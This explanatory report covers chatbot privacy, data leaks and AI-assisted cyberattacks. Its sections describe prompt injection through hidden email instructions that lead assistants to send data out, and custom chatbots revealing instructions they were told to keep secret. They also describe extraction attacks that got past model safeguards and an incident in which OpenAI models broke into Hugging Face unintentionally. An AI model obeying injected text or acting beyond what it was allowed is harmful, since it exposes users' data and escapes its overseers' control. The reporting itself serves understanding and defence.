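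With one weight, anybody can calculate the correction. No practical formula does the same for a large language model, and a company has three imperfect options:

- **Retraining without the person's data** gives the right result but costs far too much to repeat for every request. Companies can save up requests and leave the data out of the next model, though the old one stays in use until they withdraw it.
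- **Adjusting the finished model** so that it becomes less likely to produce the person's details is much cheaper. The details may come back when somebody words the question differently, and the change can damage what the model knows about similar people.
- **Filtering the output** stops the chatbot from displaying a name or an address. The information stays in the weights.

Cao and colleagues describe machine unlearning, or removing data from a trained model, as an unsolved problem. They also cite research in which users often wrongly assumed that deleting a chat or opting out of training would remove what a model had already learned. A person who wants to keep a chat out of future models has to act before the company trains on it.

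In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board advised regulators to decide case by case whether a trained model contains personal data. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting somebody's data from it, on purpose or by accident, is insignificant. If a company trained a model unlawfully, a regulator can order the company to erase part of the training data or, in a serious case, the model itself. The poster who wrote that nobody can "ever truly erase" a chat from a model is close to the truth about the technology but overstates the legal problem, since a model that can't reveal anything about a person may satisfy European law.

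### Advertisers

Several posters on r/ChatGPT were convinced that OpenAI's privacy policy let the company sell their data to anyone, including advertisers. Others imagined that insurers or lenders would buy chats and turn down people who had written about depression. Five of the 18 people Kaleva and colleagues interviewed believed other companies might receive their data, and some expected offensive advertisements about their health.

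The concern that companies would use chatbot conversations for advertising has proved better founded than the concern that they would sell them. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the advertisements and posts they see, starting that December. OpenAI said in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, and that the subject of a chat could influence which ones appear. It promised to keep conversations private from advertisers.

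Selling advertisements beside chats is different from selling the chats themselves, but the difference protects users less than it seems to. If a company shows an advertisement for a skin cream only to people who have just asked about rashes, the advertiser receives no conversations. But it can guess why anyone who clicks saw the advertisement, and it may get their name and address if they buy the cream. An insurer that wanted to reject applicants would need identifiable chats, which would be a much more serious disclosure.

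### Deleted chats, courts and police

Fifteen of Kaleva and colleagues' interviewees thought a company would probably keep copies of a chat after they had deleted it. A typical post on r/ChatGPT makes the same claim, that ChatGPT "actually hides it instead of deleting it". OpenAI normally keeps deleted chats for up to 30 days, so the claim is true only during that period. For more than four months in 2025, however, the company kept most consumers' deleted chats with no time limit.

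The reason was a lawsuit that *The New York Times* had filed against OpenAI in December 2023 for using its articles without permission. The *Times* and other publishers wanted to show that ChatGPT reproduced their work, and they argued that users who had obtained articles that way might delete the evidence. On 13 May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep all the output that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted themselves. The order did not affect ChatGPT's Enterprise and Edu plans, or business customers whose contracts prevented OpenAI from storing their data.

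OpenAI objected that the order to keep deleted chats broke its promises to users, but a higher judge upheld it. The order stopped applying to newly deleted chats on 26 September 2025. In November the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed. Removing names reduces the risk of identification but does not end it, since a chat about a rare illness in a small town can still reveal who wrote it.

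OpenAI had not lied about its 30-day rule, which has always included an exception for legal duties. But a user reading that exception would probably think of a case about their own conduct, and hardly anyone would have guessed that a copyright dispute could lead the company to keep their medical questions.

People worry more about police and prosecutors than about publishers. Ali and colleagues note that a company may have to disclose chats under a court order or a subpoena (a legal demand for evidence), or when a chat refers to imminent harm. The poster who predicted that OpenAI would comply with a government subpoena was therefore right in principle, although companies can challenge demands they consider too broad.

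Nine of Kaleva and colleagues' interviewees feared that the government would monitor chats about reproductive health. Some thought a question about abortion from an IP address in Texas might set off an alert. The idea is understandable because companies automatically screen messages for harmful requests, but the interviewees gave no example of a chatbot company reporting someone for such a question. One said they hadn't seen a case that tested how a company would respond. The more realistic danger is that police demand the chats of someone they already suspect. If police have unlocked that person's phone, they may be able to read the chats there without going to the company.

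### The sale of Character.AI

A company's promises can also stop being binding when the company fails. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 and put its assets up for sale. Disney had already agreed to make an opening bid for certain assets, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia were more concerned about the bid for the platform, which included users' conversations.

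That bidder was a company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition. It was formed on 13 November, the day before Character.AI chose its offer as the starting bid, and the contract named no parent company or investors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026). The assets included the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Users had discussed self-harm, eating disorders and sex with the characters, some of which posed as therapists or doctors. Character.AI had linked each chat to an IP address and a user profile, and had given risk scores to users it flagged.

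On 23 November, the attorneys general objected to the sale of Character.AI's chats. The company had promised in its privacy policy that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". The attorneys general argued that the proposed buyer would not have to follow that policy or honour requests to delete data, and could pass the chats on without telling anybody. They asked the court to reject the terms, and argued that any sale should exclude children's chats and other sensitive data and protect the remaining users. Hong (2026) also reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the $10 million deal put no privacy limits on the buyer. Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that the sale depended on a court order that would move the chats without asking users again.

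Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million, and Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and certain other assets. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.ai denies that this is a sale of user data to a data buyer. It says chats are moving with the platform so that people can keep using their accounts, and that no under-18 accounts or data will be transferred. The sale hearing is due on 7 and 8 December 2026.

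The company's explanation is reasonable but incomplete. Users who spent months talking to a character would lose that history if the chats stayed behind, and leaving out minors' accounts answers one of the strongest objections. But a child who gave a false age when signing up may still count as an adult. The announcement describes the buyer as "committed" to high privacy standards but lists no duties that users could enforce, such as deleting chats on request. Whether the buyer has such duties depends on the final contract and the judge's order.

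Posters who fear their chats will be sold usually worry that a financially healthy company will secretly sell them to data brokers. The Character.AI case involves a different and more public danger. A failing company is worth buying partly because of its chats, and the buyer gets all of them at once.

### What users do about it

Some people respond by warning others. Zaman, Joshi and Wu (2025), in *Privacy Concerns and ChatGPT*, read 426 posts and about 1,900 comments from r/ChatGPT, r/privacy and r/OpenAI. They found that warnings about stored messages drew long chains of replies and gradually turned into informal rules, such as treating ChatGPT like a public place. Members compared settings and posted step-by-step guides to them. Members with technical skill recommended running an open model on one's own computer. Others accepted the loss of privacy in exchange for convenience.

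The researchers chose the posts by searching for words such as "privacy" and "distrust" and then sorting them by hand, so people who never think about privacy are largely missing. They also don't report how common each response was. Their results describe well what worried users advise one another to do. Ordinary users do less than that, and interviews give a better idea of their behavior.

Cao and colleagues interviewed 21 American users, recruited between August and October 2025 without any mention of privacy. Fourteen had chosen a chatbot largely because it was popular, and ten of those took popularity as a sign that it was secure. One reasoned that if he had a problem with a tool as big as ChatGPT, "everybody else will have a problem, too". A scandal affecting millions would attract regulators, but that wouldn't undo a leak of his chats. Fifteen had consulted official documents, but 13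 of those had only skimmed them. Three had cut back on a chatbot or stopped using it because they were unsure about its security or privacy.

The sample included only people who used AI tools, so it missed anyone who had given them up completely. The pattern still matches Kaleva and colleagues' interviews, in which most people accepted the risks because the answers were useful. Abortion was the main exception. Only two of the 18 participants, both with technical backgrounds, considered any topic too sensitive to type.

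The precautions people mention protect against different things:

| Precaution | What it helps with | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out names, dates and account numbers | Makes a chat less harmful whoever reads it | The story itself may identify the writer |
| Turning off training | Keeps new chats out of future models | Storage, human review and court orders |
| Deleting chats | Leaves less for a thief, a court or a new owner to obtain | Legal holds, and anything a model has already learned |
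| Using a separate account | Keeps private chats away from an employer or a main profile | The text and the IP address |
| Running a model on one's own computer | The company never receives the text | The security of that computer, and usually a weaker model |

Some precautions are ineffective. When Kaleva and colleagues asked how people could delete their data, the answers included closing the browser and telling the chatbot to delete the conversation. Closing the browser leaves a saved chat in the account. A chatbot may reply that it has deleted a conversation, but that reply is generated text and doesn't prove that the company has deleted anything from its servers. Likewise, the posters who asked ChatGPT whether it really deletes chat history, and trusted its "yes", learned nothing about OpenAI's practice.

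### What nobody outside can check

Users can see that a switch is off or that a chat has disappeared from the list, but they can't see what happened on the server. One of Cao and colleagues' 21 interviewees had no confirmation that ChatGPT forgot a session when told to, and another doubted that the switches gave the privacy they promised. Eight questioned the credibility of the information that companies publish. These doubts don't show that companies are breaking their promises. OpenAI would risk lawsuits, fines and the loss of business customers if it secretly kept everything, as some posters believe it does, but users can't rule this out.

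Four interviewees wanted independent audits. One compared them to organic food labels, which combine government rules with private inspectors. An auditor could create test accounts, delete their chats, and search the company's servers and backups for the text 30 days later. This would test deletion directly, though only on the day of the audit and only in the systems the company disclosed.

So far, outsiders have learned most when someone forced a company to answer. Italy's order led OpenAI to give Europeans a way to opt out of training, and the newspaper lawsuit revealed that deleted chats could be kept past the 30-day limit. The Character.AI bankruptcy revealed that users' profiles carried risk scores that users could not see on their own screens.

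## How personal data leaks from chatbots

A company can follow its privacy policy and still expose users' conversations by accident. A programming error may show one person another's data, attackers may break into a supplier's systems, or a user may press "share" without realising who can open the link. People on r/ChatGPT tend to call all of these "my data leaked", but the causes and the number of people affected differ.

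### A stranger's chats in the sidebar

On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users found the titles of other people's conversations in their own chat history. Ali and colleagues quote one user who feared that their information had been mixed up with somebody else's and planned to delete their account. Others thought they had been hacked.

OpenAI traced the fault to redis-py, free software its servers used to fetch recently used information without querying the main database. The servers sent requests over shared connections and read the answers in order. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before reading the answer, the answer stayed in the connection, and the next request, possibly from another user, could receive it. Usually the mismatch caused an error, but occasionally the leftover answer was the type of data the next request expected, so the page displayed it normally. A change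 OpenAI made at 1 a.m. that day had sharply increased the number of cancelled requests.

Some users may also have seen the first message of a stranger's new conversation. The bug may have exposed the payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window, including names, addresses and the last four digits of their cards. A stranger could have seen these only by opening a misdirected confirmation email or visiting the subscription page during those hours, so OpenAI believes very few people's details were revealed. The company did not say how many subscribers it had, so the 1.2% is hard to convert into a number of people.

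Ali and colleagues consider this problem resolved. OpenAI fixed the software and added a check that stored data belongs to the user who requested it. The same kind of mistake could still happen at any service that handles millions of requests through shared connections.

Unfamiliar chats can also mean that somebody has stolen the account. In January 2024 the technology site Ars Technica reported that a user had found strangers' conversations in his history, some containing passwords for a pharmacy's website. OpenAI concluded that someone in Sri Lanka had taken over his account and was using it. The posters who thought they had been hacked in March 2023 were probably wrong, but it was sensible to check.

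### Break-ins, open folders and trackers

Services that store conversations can leak many of them at once, sometimes without a break-in. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek that anyone on the internet could open. It held more than a million log entries, some of which contained chats. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews found an unprotected storage folder belonging to 302.ai, an AI platform. *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the folder included business documents as well as chats. *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that it held more than 144,000 chat logs containing personal information, and that nobody has confirmed that a criminal opened them. The lack of confirmation is only mildly reassuring, because a thief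 would have no reason to disclose the access.

Personal data can also leak through a chatbot company's suppliers. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) describes how an attacker copied data from Mixpanel, a company that measured how people used OpenAI's website for software developers. The data included names, email addresses and rough locations, but no chats or passwords. The breach mainly affected developers, but also some ChatGPT users who had contacted the help centre. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and warned that criminals could use the details for phishing.

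A similar break-in at another chatbot company could expose what people typed, but some chatbot websites have sent this information to other companies themselves, through tracking software. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) examined 42 chatbot websites, some of them specialised in health, law or education, and recorded what their trackers sent. Twenty-one sent conversation titles, and nine sent users' messages word for word. Many also sent email addresses, which would let a tracking company connect a question about a rash with a named person. The sites had installed the trackers themselves, and users could not see this happening on the page.

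The best evidence on how often thieves get in comes from an experiment by the security company Dragos. A team there planted false secrets in about two million messages to AI services (Moore 2026, *Three breaches, endless leaks*). The secrets were passwords, web addresses and cloud-account keys that existed nowhere else, so anyone who tried one must have got it from the messages (Cornelißen 2026, *Dragos*). Between July and November 2026 the team found attackers inside at least three companies that run AI models for other businesses, none of which had noticed. Intermediaries had also read messages or passed them on, even when the sender had asked the provider not to keep any data.

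OpenRouter, a service that forwards messages to many such companies, removed three of them and said that nobody had compromised its own systems. Messages typed into ChatGPT's own website don't normally pass through this chain, but messages typed into a small app built on a rented model may do so without the user knowing. The experiment also detects only one kind of theft. A thief will try a stolen cloud key because it is worth money, but could ignore a stolen medical question or read it many times without setting off any alarm. Dragos sells security services, so it benefits from alarming results, but it is hard to explain how someone could use the planted secrets without having stolen them.

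### The share button

Most chatbots let users share a conversation by creating a copy of it at its own web address. People use the link to show a chat to a friend or colleague, but the page is public, and strangers can find it too if a search engine lists it.

When ChatGPT users shared a chat, they could tick a box to make it discoverable, with a warning that it might appear in search results. In the summer of 2025, reporters found thousands of these chats on Google. Some had enough detail to help identify the writer, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI withdrew the option, saying it gave people too many chances to share things by accident. An early count was about 4,500 chats, but 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* reports that a researcher had collected almost 100,000, including discussions of relationships and confidential contracts.

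Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, had a larger leak and gave users no warning. *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2025) reports that search engines had listed more than 370,000 of its chats, which included medical and psychological questions and at least one password. Two users *Forbes* contacted hadn't known their chats were public. Google had removed Bard chats from search results in 2023, and Meta's AI app published shared chats in a public feed without many users realising.

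The problem came back in July 2026, when Reddit users found a search phrase that brought up a long list of shared Claude chats. Some reportedly contained names, addresses and keys to cryptocurrency wallets (Nolan, 2026, *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot*). Anthropic said that it doesn't give search engines a list of shared chats and that nobody can guess the links, so they become discoverable only when people share them. That may well be accurate, but if most people press "share" to send a chat to one person, the label doesn't make clear that they are publishing it.

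Hiding the search results doesn't delete the pages, and many of the Claude links still worked after they had disappeared from Google. 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats* also found copies of shared conversations on the Internet Archive, a library of saved web pages. Luc Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute called chatbots "a privacy disaster in progress" after the Grok leak. Only chats that their owners share have these pages, but the same accident has happened at several companies, so anyone who shares a chat should assume that strangers may read it.

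### Secrets pasted at work

In spring 2023, South Korean media reported that Samsung employees had leaked company information through ChatGPT in three cases, all within about three weeks of the company allowing its chip engineers to use the program. Two employees pasted in confidential code, and a third used ChatGPT to write up the minutes of a recorded meeting. The leaks happened because employees sent the information to OpenAI's servers, not because of a fault in ChatGPT. Samsung could not get the information back, and it later banned such tools.

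Posters understand this risk well. One warned colleagues that using ChatGPT with work information probably breaches their employment contracts, and another asked whether doing so was compatible with lawyers' duty of confidentiality. The person most at risk may never have used a chatbot, since a patient or client has no say when an employee pastes in their file.

The documented harm is mostly loss of control over data. No public evidence shows that a competitor obtained Samsung's code through ChatGPT. In IBM's 2025 report on data breaches, 13% of organisations reported breaches involving AI models or applications, and 97% of those lacked proper controls on who could use the AI systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Is Getting Smarter. Is Your Supply Chain Keeping Up?* IBM studies only organisations that have already had a breach, so the 13% doesn't apply to all companies. It also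 covers failures other than employees pasting secrets into chatbots. Companies have good reasons to stay quiet about an employee's mistake, so the real number of cases is almost certainly far higher than the number that reach the news.

### Why models store repeated text

A chatbot could leak personal data that its model memorised during training. Each training passage slightly changes the model's weights to make the passage's words more likely. Changes from other texts mostly cancel the effect of a passage that appears once, but a passage copied by hundreds of websites moves the weights in the same direction hundreds of times.

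A chatbot is much more likely to reproduce a passage that is repeated in its training data, because small increases in the probability of each word multiply over the whole passage. If a model gives each correct word in a 50-word passage a probability of 0.90, the chance of producing the whole passage is about 0.5%. If repetition raises that probability to 0.99, the chance is about 60%. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) found in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* that models produced a passage that appeared ten times in their training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once, which is why companies remove duplicates.

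A language model can't store most of its training text word for word. Morris and colleagues estimated in 2025 that GPT-type models can memorise about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, a model with eight billion weights could hold about 3.6 gigabytes, while its training text might fill 60,000. A model can still store the occasional rare passage, and nobody can tell in advance which one.

### What extraction experiments found

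Researchers test for memorisation by getting a model to produce a lot of text and looking for exact matches with its likely training data. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, did this with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They checked 1,800 of the passages that seemed most likely to be memorised and confirmed that 604 were. Of these, 32 included contact details, half of them belonging to private individuals.

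GPT-2 was not trained to behave like a chatbot, and many people hoped that such training would stop these leaks. In 2023 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found a strange request that made ChatGPT drop its conversational style and produce raw text. For about $200 they extracted more than 10,000 memorised passages, and roughly 17% of the outputs they tested contained memorised personal information. They told OpenAI before publishing the method.

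More recent experiments have mostly used books, because researchers can compare the output with a known text. Cooper and colleagues (2025) found that one of Meta's large open models, Llama 3.1 70B, had memorised the first Harry Potter novel almost entirely, although the models they tested had not memorised most books. In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models*, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models with the same novel. They recovered about 96% of it from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after getting around its safeguards, 77% from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70% from Grok 3, but only 4% from GPT-4.1, which began refusing to continue. Memorisation persists despite larger models and better filters, and companies differ a lot in how well they block memorised text.

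A famous novel is close to the worst case for memorization because many websites quote it, while a private chat normally appears only once. The experiments therefore show that a model can reveal someone's details from the public web, but not that it repeats chats. Outsiders would struggle to test for repeated chats because they don't know what other people typed. Someone could tell a chatbot an invented fact and ask the next model about it, but failing to retrieve the fact would prove little.

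Training data can also expose personal information without a chatbot, because anyone can download public datasets. For *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets*, Ayrey (2026) searched every public dataset on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, and found 221,303 passwords and keys that still worked. One of them gave access to a store of personal information that may cover about 300 million people, or 3.7% of the world's population.

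### "It told me a stranger's private details"

One r/ChatGPT user had pasted in a text about charisma and asked for a summary. ChatGPT instead "doxxed" a man, meaning that it gave out his private information. Posters often take such an episode as proof that the model is repeating another user's chat. There are several possible explanations, and each would leave different traces:

| Explanation | What one would expect |
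|---|---|
| Invention | The details match nobody, or fit together badly, and change when the user asks again |
| Public web data | A search finds the same details on a website |
| The user's own material | The name appears in a pasted document, an earlier chat or ChatGPT's saved memories |
| Another person's chat | The details appear nowhere online, and other users report similar errors on the same day |

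When a chatbot gives a convincing biography of someone the user doesn't recognize, it has most often made it up, because the model is built to produce plausible text. A name, a street and a phone number in the right format look private even if no such person exists. Chatbots can also mix real and invented details. In March 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a complaint on behalf of a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT had described as the murderer of two of his children. The crime was fictional, but the number and sex of his children and the name of his home town were correct. A reader who checked only the home town could have mistaken the rest for leaked personal data.

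Public web data can still be a privacy problem. A man whose old address is on a forgotten page may not want a chatbot to give it to strangers, and deleting chats or turning off training would not have protected him.

A leak from another user's chat is possible, but the evidence for it is the weakest. The March 2023 bug put other users' chat titles in the sidebar but didn't insert their details into replies. The best-known chatbot that did repeat private messages was Iruda, released in South Korea in December 2020, before ChatGPT. It sometimes gave out real names and addresses. Its maker, Scatter Lab, had built it from messages that people had submitted to another of its apps, and it chose many of its replies from a stock of real sentences. South Korea's privacy regulator fined the company in 2021. Iruda copied from a database, whereas ChatGPT generates its replies, so the case illustrates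 the risks of careless design more than those of memorisation.

It is unclear from the post whether anyone looked up the "doxxed" man. Without that check, the best guess is that the chatbot made up his details, and the next best is that it copied them from a web page.

### Hidden instructions in mail and files

Chatbots increasingly read people's email, calendars and documents, so attackers can use prompt injection to steal them. A language model receives its user's request and the material it has to read as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. If someone asks a chatbot to summarise their inbox, one of the emails may contain instructions for the chatbot to collect information from the others and send it elsewhere, and the user may never see them.

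Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, says the danger arises when a chatbot can access private data, read text from strangers, and send information out. If any of these abilities is missing, hidden instructions can still cause a bad answer, but they can't easily be used to steal data.

Researchers have shown that the attack works on major products. The company Aim Security found a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant for businesses. A single email could have made Copilot reveal internal data without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, announced in June 2025 that it had fixed it, and said that no customers had been affected. The security company Radware found that ChatGPT's research tool had a similar weakness when connected to Gmail, and OpenAI fixed that too.

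The Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit known for its lists of software risks, ranks prompt injection first among the risks to applications built on language models. The ranking is based more on specialists' judgement than on a count of victims. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection. It compared the problem with an older attack on databases, which programmers can prevent by keeping commands separate from data. Language models have no such separation, so the agency advises developers to limit what a manipulated chatbot could do.

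The posters who worry about chatbots leaking personal data are mainly developers. Some had made custom versions of ChatGPT and found that other users could get at the private instructions and documents inside. One had told the chatbot not to reveal them, but it revealed them anyway. The risk is small for people who only type questions, and it grows with each account they connect to the chatbot.

### Which leaks have done the most harm

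Few people can trace a fraud or an embarrassment back to a chatbot, so there is more public evidence of exposed data than of resulting harm. The ranking below is therefore a judgement, based mainly on how much private material outsiders could read, and then on signs that somebody misused it.

| Rank | Route | What is on record | Attention from posters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shared links | Hundreds of thousands of readable chats | Not among the main themes on r/ChatGPT up to July 2024 |
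| 2 | Break-ins and open storage | Attackers inside three providers; more than 144,000 chat logs left open at one company | High |
| 3 | Pasting at work | A few known cases, probably many hidden ones | High |
| 4 | Software faults | Chat titles and some payment details in 2023 | High after the bug |
| 5 | Prompt injection | Working attacks by researchers, few known victims | Mostly from developers |
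| 6 | Memorised chats | No well-documented case in a current chatbot | Regular |

The top two, shared links and break-ins, could easily change places. Anybody can count public shared links, but companies may never discover a break-in, and people who steal messages are more dangerous than people who stumble on them. Prompt injection could rise quickly as more people let chatbots manage their mail. Shared links may get more attention now, since the large leaks came after the posts Ali and colleagues studied.

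Fear of hackers was strong from the beginning. In *Understanding privacy concerns in ChatGPT*, Alkamli and Alabduljabbar (2024) sorted early tweets on privacy and security by keyword and put 82.1% under unauthorised access, 16.2% under what users type in and 1.8% under the use of public data. The 82.1% figure overstates worry about leaks, because its keywords included "attack", "hack" and "threat", which also occur in tweets about criminals using ChatGPT against others. In the researchers' survey of 67 users, mostly in Saudi Arabia, the gap was much smaller, with 43.3% very concerned about unauthorised access and 29.9% about public data.

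Posters are therefore broadly right about break-ins and pasted secrets, but they worry too much about a model repeating their chats and not enough about shared links. Many recommend turning off training, which mainly addresses the route at the bottom of the table. Deleting old shared links takes a few minutes and would do more for many people.

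## Cyberattacks and insecure code

Posts about chatbots and cybersecurity mix two worries. Some people fear that criminals will use chatbots to defraud them or break into computers. Others fear that chatbots write insecure code for programmers, which criminals can then attack without using a chatbot.

Crime got most of the attention on Twitter. Koonchanok and colleagues found that cybersecurity was one of the larger topics there. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Public Sentiment Towards ChatGPT's Privacy Implications* (Tang and Bashir, 2024) lists malicious phishing among the most popular topics in tweets about ChatGPT and privacy, along with data privacy, international policy and employees' data. The overall tone was largely neutral, so many of these tweets probably passed on warnings or news.

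Much of the early talk about hacking was guesswork. In a sample of tweets about ChatGPT and computer security, *A Qualitative Study on Using ChatGPT for Software Security* (2024) found that malicious hacking came up mainly in tweets speculating about what the program might do. One claimed that ChatGPT "can turn anyone into a ransomware and malware threat actor". Ransomware is malware, or malicious software, that locks a victim's files until they pay. Programmers have worried more about the security of AI-generated code, especially code from GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as they type.

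### What AI adds to an attack

An attack on an organisation usually starts with choosing a target. The attackers then trick somebody into letting them in or exploit a flaw in the software, move through the network, and steal or lock the data. In January 2024 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged how much AI would help with each step over the next two years. This is a simplified version of the table in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, where "considerable" stands for what the agency calls simply "uplift", a level between moderate and significant:

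| Step | Leading states | Other states and organised crime | Novices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Moderate | Moderate | Considerable |
| Phishing and other deception | Considerable | Considerable | Significant, from a low base |
| Malware and tools to exploit flaws | Possible | Minimal | Moderate, from a low base |
| Moving through a network | Minimal | Minimal | None |
| Stealing data | Considerable | Considerable | Considerable |

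The NCSC expected AI to help novices most with deception, which depends on writing well. It expected much less help with the technical steps, because advanced uses would need expertise and good training data that few attackers had. The table contains expert judgements, some based on secret intelligence, so outsiders can't check how the agency reached them.

### Phishing

Language models make it easier for criminals to send convincing phishing messages to many people. Criminals used to have to choose between sending the same clumsy message to many people and taking the time to write a convincing one to a single person. A model can summarise what is publicly known about a person and write to them in their own language, without the mistakes that often give phishing away.

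Fred Heiding and colleagues tested AI-written phishing emails on 101 volunteers in 2024. Of those who got an ordinary phishing email, 12% clicked the link. The share was 54% for emails written by human experts, 54% for emails an AI system researched and wrote by itself, and 56% when a person helped the system. Each group had only about 25 people, so the trial can't show that AI matches human experts, but the gap between 12% and 54% is too large to be due to chance. The AI's research on the volunteers was accurate and useful in 88% of cases.

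Click rates depend heavily on who gets the message and what it offers. In a 2025 test by Reuters and Heiding, about 11% of 108 older Americans clicked on chatbot-written emails. The emails were not personalized, and the participants were volunteers, as in the earlier trial. Neither figure measures how many people would go on to enter a password.

Saving fraudsters time probably matters more than making their messages more persuasive. A fraudster who needs half an hour to research and write each message can send 16 in an eight-hour day, which brings about nine clicks if 54% of recipients click. Software that produces 1,000 messages a day would bring 110 clicks even if only 11% of recipients clicked.

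Crime figures don't clearly show such a jump. Complaints of phishing and spoofing to the FBI's internet crime centre fell from about 299,000 in 2023 to about 193,000 in 2024, while reported losses from all internet crime rose from $12.5 billion to $16.6 billion. More convincing messages could explain this pattern, because fewer people would recognise and report them and those who were fooled would lose more. But so could investment fraud and changes in what people report.

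The *International AI Safety Report 2026* nevertheless judges it very likely that AI contributed to the recent growth in phishing and deepfakes (faked video or audio of real people). It cites a 32% rise in attacks on people's accounts and identities in the first half of 2025. It also reasons that AI is clearly capable of the task and that several sources have seen criminals using it. These are good reasons to think AI contributed, but they don't show how much.

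### Malware

The tweet about ChatGPT turning anyone into a criminal was wrong at the time. In March 2023, David C and Paul J, two technical directors at the NCSC, wrote in *ChatGPT and large language models* that there was only a low risk of an unskilled attacker using a model to write highly capable malware. Models could produce convincing code that didn't work, and a beginner couldn't tell good code from bad. An expert could spot the mistakes, but could write a complex program faster from scratch. The two directors added that this would change as models improved.

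By 2025 criminals were routinely using chatbots for malware. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of them, or about 560, had used AI to build tools for attacks, such as malware. Building such tools was the most common use. However, the sample includes only accounts that Anthropic caught, and a request for malware is much easier to recognise than a request for a phishing email written as an ordinary letter from a bank. Phishing could be more common among the accounts that Anthropic did not detect.

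The report also doesn't measure whether the malware worked. The International AI Safety Report addresses this by looking at trends in attacks. One security company counted 87% more ransomware and other destructive attacks, and another found that ten major ransomware groups had stolen 92.7% more data. The safety report's experts think AI played a limited, secondary role in these increases, although some attackers probably wouldn't have tried without it. They also describe experimental malware that contacts an AI service while it runs so that it can rewrite itself and avoid detection. This malware stops working properly once the service closes the attacker's account.

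In November 2025, Anthropic reported a more worrying case, in which an attacker used Claude to automate 80–90% of the work of an intrusion and people stepped in only for the main decisions. If that becomes normal, the number of skilled people will limit the number of attacks less than it does now.

### Finding flaws in software

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a program do what its owner didn't intend. When the program's maker discovers the flaw, it releases a security update, or patch. A flaw the maker doesn't know about is called a zero-day, because the maker has had zero days to fix it.

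Language models became good at finding security flaws before they became good at most other parts of an attack, partly because they can read so much public code. In one competition, an AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted, as well as some accidental ones. Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw in a widely used database program. Performance was still uneven in 2025, when one system finished in the top 3% of a hacking contest for high-school students but solved nothing in a professional one. Models also did worse without access to a program's source code, which attackers often lack.

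That unevenness shrank quickly in 2026. In a July post, Anthropic describes its model Claude Mythos Preview as able to find and exploit vulnerabilities autonomously. The same month, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without anyone intending it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and OpenAI later admitted that it could have reacted sooner. Early posters imagined criminals giving chatbots orders, and few seem to have considered that a model might attack someone without a criminal involved.

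### From "low risk" to "months"

Official warnings became much more urgent between 2023 and 2026. In 2023 the two NCSC directors expected phishing to improve and attackers to try unfamiliar techniques. By January 2024 the agency thought AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of attacks over the next two years, mainly by improving familiar methods. The agency assumed there would be no major breakthrough in AI during that time.

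In May 2025 the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* predicted that the most significant development would be the use of AI to find and exploit software flaws. Attackers were already exploiting flaws within days of public disclosure, and the agency expected AI to shorten that time. It considered fully automated advanced attacks unlikely before 2027, a term British intelligence analysts use for a chance of roughly 25–35%.

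The International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, found strong evidence that criminals and states use AI in attacks. It was uncertain whether AI had increased the overall scale and severity of attacks, since better detection can also raise the number recorded. In June the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies, from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, wrote in *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026) that they expected the newest models to transform both attack and defence. They added, "The timeline is not years, it is months." In August OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies also warned that organisations had months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

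The 2023 assessment described that year reasonably well and warned that it would become outdated. Since then, the models' abilities, which laboratories can test, have grown faster than the evidence of damage, so the newest warnings are largely forecasts based on those abilities. The people making them have more information than the public, but several of the companies that signed the August letter also sell security products.

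### The weaknesses in encryption

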